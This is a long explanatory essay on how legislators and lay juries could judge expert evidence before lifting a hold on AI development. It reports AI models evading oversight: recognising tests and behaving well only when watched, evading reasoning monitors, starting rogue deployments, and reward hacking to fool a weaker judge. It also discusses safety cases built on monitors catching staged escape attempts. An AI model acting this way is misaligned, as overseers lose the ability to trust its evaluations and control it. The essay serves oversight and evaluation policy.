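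Dahl's treatment of risk bears most directly on the resumption decision. He imagines choosing between two strategies. The first has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, nearly everyone in the United States dies. The second is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill only about a quarter of the population. Dahl says experts can't have an expert answer to such a choice. Adding numbers makes his point clearer. If the chance of war is 10% under the first strategy and 40% under the second, the average number of deaths is about the same, because 10% of everyone equals 40% of a quarter of everyone. But hardly anybody would be indifferent between the two, and no amount of knowledge about missiles can determine which to prefer.

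Experts aren't especially consistent about risk. Dahl describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the same choice was worded differently, most people switched, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. This removes one reason for thinking that experts choose better, though it isn't evidence that lay people choose well. It also suggests that a panel and an assembly might both respond differently to "a 99% chance of survival" and "a 1% chance of extinction".

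Some of Dahl's arguments don't apply to AI. His guardians would hold power permanently, and the people could take it back only by revolution. The proposals for ending a hold wouldn't give anyone that kind of power, so the terrible record of twentieth-century dictatorships, which he uses against guardianship, is weak evidence against a panel that Congress could abolish. He also argues that people in a democracy have a chance to learn from its mistakes, which is true of most mistakes but not of one that kills everybody.

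In a 1953 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), Dahl wrote that it was scarcely debatable that democratic processes didn't work effectively for atomic energy policy. Three decades later he thought that Americans had "turned over to a small group of people decisions of incalculable importance" and that it was very unclear how they could take back control. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival* quotes this passage and gives his explanation of why delegating to experts may not solve the problem. He argued that people can delegate authority safely only if they understand the terms on which they are handing it over. If they don't know enough for that, they alienate their authority, meaning that they lose it, and the system is really a guardianship even though elections continue.

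Robert Dahl's remedy was to improve public information and use new technology to bring it to everyone, according to Schaefer's *Review of Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1986). Foreign Policy In Focus called his proposals "so much tweaking" and noted that technology had since made many of them a reality. People now have far more information than in 1985, but it would be hard to argue that they have much more control over nuclear weapons.

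But some obstacles to controlling nuclear weapons are particular to them. Van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* lists concentrated executive power, secrecy and the difficulty of agreeing on a strategy in advance. A president may have only minutes to decide whether to launch, while a decision to resume AI development could take months. Much of the evidence could also be public, even if companies kept some secrets. The issue is still as complex as any Dahl dealt with.

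### Handing over the means but keeping the aims

If Dahl is right that authority can be either delegated or lost, the obvious middle position is to delegate it carefully. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues for a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims, while politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Christiano is a committed democrat, but Brennan quotes him as saying it is hard to see how citizens could meet "even moderate standards" in their beliefs about how to achieve those aims. They would need to learn an immense amount of social science on top of their other work.

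The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a democracy should keep some decisions at a distance from elected politicians, who may decide for bad reasons. For instance, a governing party shouldn't draw constituency boundaries. Giving the job to an independent commission can increase the people's control, provided they set its terms and can challenge what it does.

Under a capability hold, a legislature might pass a law allowing the permitted level to rise by one step if the chance of catastrophe over the next ten years is below 0.1%. A body of specialists would decide whether a proposed step met that standard. Legislators could dismiss its members, change the threshold or take back the power to decide. Nobody would rule merely because they knew best, so the arrangement avoids Estlund's objection. It also gives the factual question to people competent to answer it, as Brennan would want.

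But aims and means can't be fully separated here. Because of inductive risk, specialists make value judgements while producing the estimate, so two honest panels could apply the same 0.1% limit and reach opposite decisions. A panel would also have to interpret the law. Suppose AI systems ran most of the economy and people could in principle switch them off, but doing so would cause mass hunger. Whether that counts as a catastrophe depends on how much human control matters, which is a question about aims that the panel would have to answer before making its estimate.

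People also revise their aims when they learn what achieving them would require. A public that had insisted on a risk of no more than 0.1% might accept 1% after hearing that the last reduction would take 40 years. It might also become stricter on learning that one more year of research would halve the risk. A legislature that fixed its limit at the start and then left everything to the panel would miss both changes in public opinion.

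Supporters of delegation can answer that technical questions and questions of value needn't be perfectly separated. A surgeon who finds something unexpected may stop and ask the patient what he wants, and a panel could likewise send a question of value back to the legislature. This would work for large, obvious questions, such as what counts as a catastrophe, but less well for the many small judgements inside a safety case, which the specialists may not recognise as judgements of value.

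Revocation is a harder problem because a decision to lift a hold is much more difficult to reverse than a wrong interest rate. A central bank can change its rate a month later, and an unhappy government can replace the bank's governor. The power to revoke is therefore most useful before development resumes. A law could provide for it by requiring a delay of some months between the panel's finding and the resumption, giving legislators or an assembly time to intervene. But they would have to decide whether the specialists had done their job properly, and Dahl feared that most people don't know enough to tell.

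## How a non-expert can judge evidence about alignment

Suppose two specialists appear before legislators who are deciding whether to end a hold. One says the safety case is sound, and the other says the model probably recognized that it was being tested. Both have doctorates and sound certain. The legislators can't rerun the tests, so they have to decide whom to believe.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another while remaining a novice. He listed five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

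1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what people who assess experts think of them, including their formal qualifications
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Goldman was neither optimistic nor pessimistic about the novice's chances. Some philosophers are more pessimistic because they think using this evidence well itself requires expertise. The novice's chances depend a lot on the subject, and alignment is harder than climate change, the best-known test of the method.

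### The easier case of climate change

*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011) argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can work out whom to trust about global warming without understanding the physics. They need to find out whether the people making a claim know the subject, are honest and respond to criticism, and then whether the people who pass these tests agree with one another.

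For knowledge, she ranks people from lay people, through scientists in other fields, up to the leaders of the field itself. Signs of dishonesty include misleading statistics and money from someone with a stake in the answer. Her test for responding to criticism needs the least background. For example, someone who denies evolution says that there are no fossils between one species and another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged animal to modern whales, and the denier just repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that the denier hasn't answered.

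Climate science does well on all of this. In one survey that Anderson cites, 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to it. An opposing petition had 31,072 signers, but only about 1,400 of them claimed a doctorate in a related subject. Anderson found these facts on Wikipedia or through its links.

But many people don't use the ability Anderson describes. In 2010, 48% of Americans thought claims about the seriousness of global warming were exaggerated. One reason is that people are more likely to accept someone as an expert if that person says what they want to hear. She describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people an author with strong academic credentials. When the author said global warming was a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values called him a trustworthy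 expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When he said the risk was low, the figures were 51% and 86%.

AI may be less prone to this for now, since Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the same statement about it. That could change quickly if one party backed resuming development and the other backed continuing the hold.

### How the experts argue

Goldman distinguishes between following an expert's argument and observing how well the expert defends it. A novice who can't follow the argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none, and may infer that the first knows more. But Goldman warns that a well-coached witness can also reply quickly and smoothly. That warning matters more now that AI systems can out-argue skilled people and help write testimony.

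In debates about alignment, the test identifies the weakest debaters. If a critic says that a monitoring tool misses slow attempts to escape, and the developer replies only that it has a monitoring tool, legislators can see that the developer hasn't answered the objection. But well-informed people on both sides have been answering one another for years, and a listener will often judge them evenly matched.

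A bad argument can also have a true conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case that its models posed little risk through automating AI research. METR (2026) found that the company's report didn't adequately support this conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey of how people used the model, and the survey's sample size and wording had problems. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. A legislator who rightly discounted Anthropic's argument would therefore have been wrong to infer that the models were dangerous.

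### How many experts agree

It seems obvious that two experts are better than one. Goldman shows when they aren't. Suppose that an expert, X, says that a model is safe, and a second expert, Y, agrees. Y's agreement adds something only if

P(Y agrees | X says safe, and the model is safe) > P(Y agrees | X says safe, but the model is unsafe).

If the two probabilities are equal, Y is just repeating X, even if Y sometimes dissents.

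Suppose an expert, X, calls a safe model safe 80% of the time and an unsafe one safe 20% of the time. A legislator who thinks a model has a 50% chance of being safe should raise that to 80% if X approves it. If a second expert, Y, is equally reliable and judges independently, Y's approval should raise it to about 94%. If Y instead goes along with X nine times in ten whether or not X is right, the legislator should stay at 80%, even if a hundred more experts like Y approve the model.

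Agreement between experts can count as evidence even if they didn't work in complete isolation. One expert might run a separate experiment, or might search another's reasoning for flaws the other hadn't considered and find none. Legislators can therefore ask what each expert did before agreeing. Someone who read a developer's report and found it persuasive adds much less evidence than someone who examined the raw logs.

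For alignment, though, there is little expert agreement for a non-expert to weigh. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they invited. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more. A majority also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

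These numbers are less reliable than they look. People asked only about catastrophes caused by an inability to control AI gave a median of 10%, while people asked about AI catastrophes of every kind gave a median of 5%, even though the broader category must be at least as likely. Different people answered each version, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. The answers are also three years old, and AI has improved greatly since.

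### Why worried and sceptical forecasters didn't converge

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get the two sides to agree by holding a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. They debated for months, with prizes for persuasive arguments. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

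The Institute then chose 22 people who disagreed even more strongly and had them work together for eight weeks in 2023. The worried group, all specialists, gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

The participants could describe each other's reasons, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main cause of their disagreement. They agreed on much of what would happen by 2030 and disagreed mostly about the decades after that. The sceptics expected slower change and wanted strong evidence for an extraordinary claim. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments about what would happen once machines were more capable than people. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics putting the chance of AI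 doing severe harm to humanity at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

The researchers also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would discover that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

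METR has since published some evidence of that kind. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them highly robust. It is debatable whether that would count as the event the forecasters had in mind, and even if it did, it probably wouldn't settle their argument.

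Legislators can't resolve the disagreement by averaging, because the result depends on which average they use. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for combining estimates of very different sizes, is about 1.5%. With a risk threshold of 5%, the hold would stay in place under the ordinary average and end under the geometric mean.

Anderson advises lay people to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus. That works for beliefs but less well for decisions. Under most current proposals for a halt, suspending judgement would mean that the halt continues, so her advice would favour those who oppose resuming development.

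### Qualifications and the people who assess experts

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio are among the best-known people warning about AI catastrophe, while LeCun has dismissed the fear for years. All three are at the top of Anderson's ladder, so a legislator can't use it to choose between them. The ladder also measures skill at building AI, and judging its dangers may require a different skill.

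Qualifications work when the people who award them agree on the basics of their subject. Medical examiners, for example, can fail a student who can't read an X-ray. Alignment researchers have no similar agreement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" at best and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may also do well on alignment benchmarks because it learned to game them during training.

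Evaluators such as METR, where Cotra works, come closest to assessing the developers' experts, but someone then has to assess the evaluators. Cotra says evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, so that outside scientists can tell a tough investigation from a friendly one. A legislator could rely on those scientists, but only if the evidence is published.

### Who gains from the answer

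Interests are the easiest of the five for a non-specialist to check. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader doesn't need to understand chemotherapy to see that sponsorship may have influenced the conclusions.

In AI, the hint is harder to act on, because a committee that ignored everyone who works for a developer would lose much of the best information. It can at least notice which way their interests point. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is awkward for his employer, Anthropic, which makes it more telling than the same number from a campaigner. (Some critics reply that warnings of this kind also advertise how powerful the product is.)

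Evaluators have interests too. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But it can't investigate a company without that company's permission. METR acknowledges that any of the four companies in its early 2026 pilot could have withdrawn partway through without the public knowing. It also says it was reluctant to contest redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, though it stands by its conclusions. Admitting this makes METR easier to trust, but it is also a reason to want evaluators with a legal right of access.

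People who warn about AI can gain from alarm too, because it brings funding to their research. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is more serious than one person's financial interest, because outsiders find it much harder to see.

### Track records

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see who was right. People can identify experts by checking their old predictions, without becoming experts themselves.

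Nobody has a track record with AI systems that surpass people at nearly everything. Nobody can check whether such a system will act as intended until someone has built and used it, and a serious enough failure could kill everyone.

Forecasters have track records on AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The specialists were less wrong, but both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Institute found no clear link between the accuracy of participants' early predictions and how worried they were about AI. This record gives reason to doubt anyone's confident timetable, but it doesn't show who is right about the danger.

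If a hold ended one step at a time, legislators could create a better record by requiring the developer and its critics to predict in writing how each new model would behave, such as how often it would try to evade oversight in its first three months of use inside the company. After several steps, anyone could see whose predictions had been more accurate. This would work for faults that grow gradually, but not for a model that behaved well only until it was strong enough that it no longer had to. The developer's record would look best just before such a model started to misbehave.

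### When a model recognises a test

Goldman's five tests are for judging people. Alignment adds a difficulty that climate scientists don't face, because a model may react to being studied. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

A rough calculation shows how much it can matter whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose legislators think there is a 20% chance that a new model is misaligned, and they have a test that catches a misaligned model 90% of the time and never flags an aligned one. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 2.4%. Now suppose a misaligned model would recognise the test nine times in ten and behave well whenever it did. The legislators would see the same pass, but it would lower the chance only from 20% to about 19%.

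The problem is getting worse. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the testing document published with the model) in November 2026, OpenAI reported more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether it has recognised a test, so a model that can evade these monitors may also be able to hide that it has recognised one.

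A model can recognise a test without having bad intent, just as an honest employee may know that an auditor is watching and behave exactly as usual. But *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that joint work by OpenAI and Apollo, an evaluator, has demonstrated that this awareness does change a model's behaviour in at least some cases. A model can also mistake reality for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did with the live internet.

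If a model tries to disable its monitoring during a test, the result is informative to legislators whether or not the model knew that the situation was artificial. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, mostly weakens good results, and the case for ending a hold depends on those. Evidence from ordinary use inside the company is better because the model has less reason to suspect a test, but only the company and the people it gives access to can see that evidence.

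### Evidence that outsiders can't see

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

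Anyone deciding whether to end a hold would want to know how much AI R&D has accelerated, because that bears on how fast development would go after a restart. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a good reason, and it would still apply during a hold, when rivals would be storing up ideas for the restart.

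The main published measurement gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Readers can check that range but not the private evidence that led METR to settle on about two, so they are still in a weak position to judge its estimate.

An earlier document shows how much omissions can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly be above two. The public sentence wasn't false, but it sounded much more certain than the private version.

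METR also reviewed that August report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both organizations had seen the private evidence, and outsiders had no way to judge which was right about the threshold.

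This falls short of the standard Cotra set in September. She wanted readers to have to trust only that evaluators weren't lying, not that they had judged hard scientific questions correctly. A legislature, unlike ordinary readers, can compel disclosure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Members could read it in private, but voters would then have to trust them instead of METR.

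### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Outsiders depend heavily on the terms under which evaluators work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished version of a model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both give outside evaluators access, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. One of them, Transluce, describes its task in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as judging how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

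| | At Anthropic | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff; other evaluators have less access | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| How long | No end date announced for METR | Four months for Apollo Research's team of six, six weeks for Transluce |
| What they may see | Internal tools and systems, nearly as freely as the company's own risk team | Whatever falls within a scope agreed in advance |
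| What they may publish | METR publishes its own conclusions; Anthropic can't veto them but can redact non-public information | Their own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Whether they may say what is missing | METR may disclose redactions and say whether its findings depend on them | Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Sam Altman promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge.

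The evaluators' right to say what is missing from a report may be the most useful term for a non-expert. A legislator who reads that a finding depends on redacted evidence knows what to ask for next. Without that right, a heavily censored report could look complete. But both arrangements are voluntary, so they cover only companies that chose to take part, which may not be the ones that most need watching. Neither arrangement gives evaluators the power to stop a model's development.

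### Questions that need no technical training

A legislator or a juror could get a long way with these:

1. Has each side answered the other's best objection, or only repeated itself?
2. Who pays each expert, and who would gain from the decision?
3. Did the experts who agree examine the evidence separately, or did they rely on the same tests?
4. What did each side predict about the last model, and who was closer?
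5. How often did the model show signs of recognising a test, and did it behave the same way in ordinary use?
6. Who decided what the evaluators could see, and did any of their conclusions depend on evidence they couldn't publish?
7. What result would have persuaded the developer that the model was unsafe?

The seventh is useful because a developer who can't name such a result hasn't really run a test. The others take some research, and a hearing where witnesses can question one another would help.

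A model could be unsafe even if all seven questions have good answers, because honest, independent experts with fine records can all be wrong about a kind of system that nobody has built before. The answers also don't give a probability of catastrophe, so they can't show whether the risk is below a threshold of 1% or 0.1%, and they don't help legislators choose the threshold. Bad answers are easier to act on. If the experts all relied on one test, the model often recognised it and the company withheld the logs, legislators have good grounds to refuse permission for now, even though the model may turn out to be safe.

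## Hearings, safety cases and debates before lay judges

Even a legislator who asks good questions can get incomplete answers, because a witness who testifies unopposed can choose what to leave out. Several procedures are meant to prevent this by requiring specialists to set out their reasoning so that an opponent can challenge it.

### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" for cases where a government has to act before scientists agree. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), the plan had three rules: the institution would separate the scientific part of a decision from its political and moral parts, have different people argue and judge, and publish its findings. Kantrowitz later added cross-examination. The judges would be scientists, preferably from a neighbouring field so that they had fewer fixed opinions. Under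 a capability hold, such a court could rule on whether a monitoring tool catches 98% of escape attempts, but not on whether that rate is high enough.

A task force under President Ford worked out the details of the court in 1976. The court's report would list the statements both sides accepted, the disputed statements with the court's findings, and the points on which nobody had grounds for a finding. By January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed a test of the court. Jimmy Carter replaced Ford days later, the White House turned to other priorities, and nobody held a full-scale test.

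Barry Casper criticized the plan, arguing that choosing which questions to put to the court already involves values. Others feared that a supreme court of science would silence dissent. The nickname "science court", which came from a journalist, also hurt the plan.

Allan Mazur, a sociologist on the task force, tried part of the procedure on a dispute over whether high-voltage power lines harm health. The leading scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreement with each other. He had one side list its factual claims, passed on the other side's criticisms, and sent the revised list back. *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) reports that in this and a few similar university trials, the two sides disagreed about much less than anyone had thought. Nobody could settle any of the remaining disputes, usually for lack of data. Mazur concluded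 that the court didn't need judges, only a referee to help the two sides write down where they agreed and disagreed.

Mazur also thought the fears about mixing facts with values were exaggerated, because in practice people could always ask a factual question separately. This argument is less convincing for alignment, where researchers' values can affect how they count ambiguous test runs. But exchanging written claims would at least reveal those runs.

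He also found that the side losing the policy fight always wanted a hearing, and the winning side had to be talked into it. During a hold, developers would want a hearing, while supporters of the hold could do better by staying away. A law might therefore have to guarantee that somebody argues the case for the hold.

### Pamuk's citizen jury

The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk revived the idea of a science court in her book *Politics and Expertise*, but with ordinary people as the jury. In the Undark interview *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she calls the original proposal elitist and rejects its separation of fact from value. In her version, scientists on two sides of a policy question would cross-examine each other, and randomly chosen citizens would then pick one of the two policies. One of her examples is the choice between strict Covid lockdowns and looser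 rules. For AI, the question might be whether companies may train models one step above the current limit.

This solves one of Kantrowitz's problems, because specialists can't hide a risk threshold inside a finding of fact if the jurors apply their own. But it also means that a legislature can't tell from a no vote whether the jurors disbelieved the evidence or believed it and found the risk unacceptable. More testing might change their minds if they disbelieved the evidence, but probably not if they objected to the risk. Asking the jurors to vote separately on the evidence and the policy would help the legislature tell the difference.

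Pamuk also wants a public record. She mentions an Obama-era moratorium on research with lethal pathogens, which the government reversed three years later, and says it is very hard to find out what the reasoning was. Her jury would only advise, according to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024). Stern (2022), reviewing her book, worries that legislators could ignore the verdict and that many jurors would arrive with their minds partly made up.

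### A small safety case

A hearing works better if the developer has to put its whole argument in writing first. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) sets out such an argument for frontier AI in a diagram that readers can trace from a top-level goal down to the evidence. It also argues that a safety case has to consider risks throughout a system's life, not only at deployment.

In this simplified example with invented numbers, a developer wants to train a model one step above the limit and use it only inside the company. Its top claim is that doing so adds at most 0.2% to the chance of catastrophe over two years.

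| Supporting claim | Evidence | What a lay reader can check | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model probably won't try to escape or take control (at most a 5% chance) | Alignment tests and records of ordinary use for the last three models | Whether behaviour improved from one model to the next, and whether critics saw the logs | That the trend will continue in a more capable model, and that the models weren't behaving well only because they recognised the tests |
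| If it tries, monitoring will stop it (at most a 2% chance of failure) | 200 staged escape attempts, of which the monitors caught 196 | The count, and who designed the attempts | That the staged attempts were as clever as the model's own would be |
| One permitted step won't turn into several (at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this way) | Inspectors' records of computing power, and a rehearsal of withdrawing a model | Whether the rehearsal took place, and whether inspectors can visit unannounced | That the records are complete |

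The first two claims together give 5% × 2%, or 0.1%, and the third adds another 0.1%, for a total of 0.2%. This assumes that the 2% holds for a model that is really trying to escape. If such a model would get past the monitors 20% of the time, the total rises to 1.1%, more than five times the limit. A lay reader can check this arithmetic and ask why 2% is the right figure, though answering that question takes a specialist.

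Some checks need an outsider with other skills. A statistician who knew nothing about AI could point out that catching 196 of 200 attempts isn't enough to show that the monitors miss at most 2%. If their true miss rate were 4%, a test of 200 attempts would still have nearly a one in ten chance of producing four or fewer misses.

A lay reader of a safety case can mostly check whether the evidence exists and whether the arithmetic is right. But they have to take the inference from today's models to the next one on trust, and the case's top-level claim depends on that inference.

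Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched a different safety case in 2025, in which developers train a model to be honest by having it debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that this works only if debate gives a reliable training signal and further assumptions hold, for example about arguments too complicated for a judge to find the flaw. Whether a weaker judge can pick the right side therefore matters both for hearings and for one proposed way of making the models safe.

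### Debates with a known answer

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge decides which answer is right. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

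In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this on science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Software checked every quotation against the story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about Covid-19, on which people already had opinions. In the newest study of this kind, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic.

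| Human judges | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 78%, against 60% unaided | 88%, against 60% unaided |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Down 1.3% | Up 6.9% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% before, 49% after | 41% before, 58% after |

Debate helped in all three studies. But in the newest, 42% of judges were still wrong after the debate, when guessing between the two possible answers would have left 50% wrong. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy further.

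*Confirmation bias* (2025), however, reports two studies in which people with structured help did no better than people who consulted a strong model that was free to give its own answer. This doesn't contradict the results in the first and last rows of the table, where the advisers had to defend an assigned answer. Those advisers are the better comparison for a hearing, though, because a company that wants to resume will argue that its model is safe whether or not it is.

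In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. When one side slanted its case, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the right person. Only about 30% of the judges could tell which side was slanting its case. The researchers used only slanted debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the typical effect may be smaller.

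The same judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That averages about 52%, barely better than chance. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so part of the gap may come from the stories themselves. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found instead that the second speaker had the advantage when AI debaters took turns. Having both sides submit their arguments at the same time would be safer.

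### AI systems as judges

For training, companies would need AI judges, which are cheaper than human ones. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate worked better than having a single adviser defend an assigned answer. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did little or no better than having the judge answer alone. This suggests that much of the improvement in the story experiment came from giving judges facts they lacked.

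Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In those pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving a wrong answer is the mistake to worry about most when ending a hold. A single critique did about as well as a longer exchange.

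Google DeepMind has also used debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write maths solutions that a weaker AI judge would approve. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its scores rose while its real accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy slightly (from about 73% to about 75%) and kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. But in early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit its word count.

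### When nobody knows the answer

All these researchers could measure accuracy because they knew the answers. Nobody knows yet whether a more capable model will behave well.

Part of an alignment dispute resembles the story experiment. Logs record what a model did in a particular test run, so a debater can quote them and software can check the quotation. Debate could plausibly help there as much as it did with the stories. But there are no logs for a model that doesn't exist yet. Khan and colleagues warn that, without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it is right.

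If both AI debaters are copies of the model whose safety is in question, they might have a reason to hide the same fact. Khan and colleagues used models whose training favoured honesty, and say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. Using human critics or a model from a different developer on at least one side would be safer.

Researchers could test whether the gains carry over by holding debates on questions whose answers will later become known, such as how a new model will behave in its first months of internal use. The results would be better evidence than another reading test but, like any track record, would miss a model that was strategically delaying misbehavior.

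### What the procedures need

The two sides need roughly equal resources. A frontier company could bring a hundred researchers and its best model to a hearing against a nonprofit with a staff of five. Setting equal word limits costs nothing, but critics would also need strong models and plenty of computing time, because a critic who is no better than the judge at finding faults adds little. The developer could pay for this through a public fund, provided the developer didn't choose the critics.

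Critics and judges also need the raw evidence, including anything a company redacts from the public version, so that they can base their reasoning on it. In the detective study, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though the first group may just have been more careful readers.

Finally, the judge must be able to answer "not shown". When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. On the harder questions used by Carro and colleagues, the same cut-off raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. Raising the cut-off to 85% left barely a quarter of the verdicts, and only 75% of those were correct.

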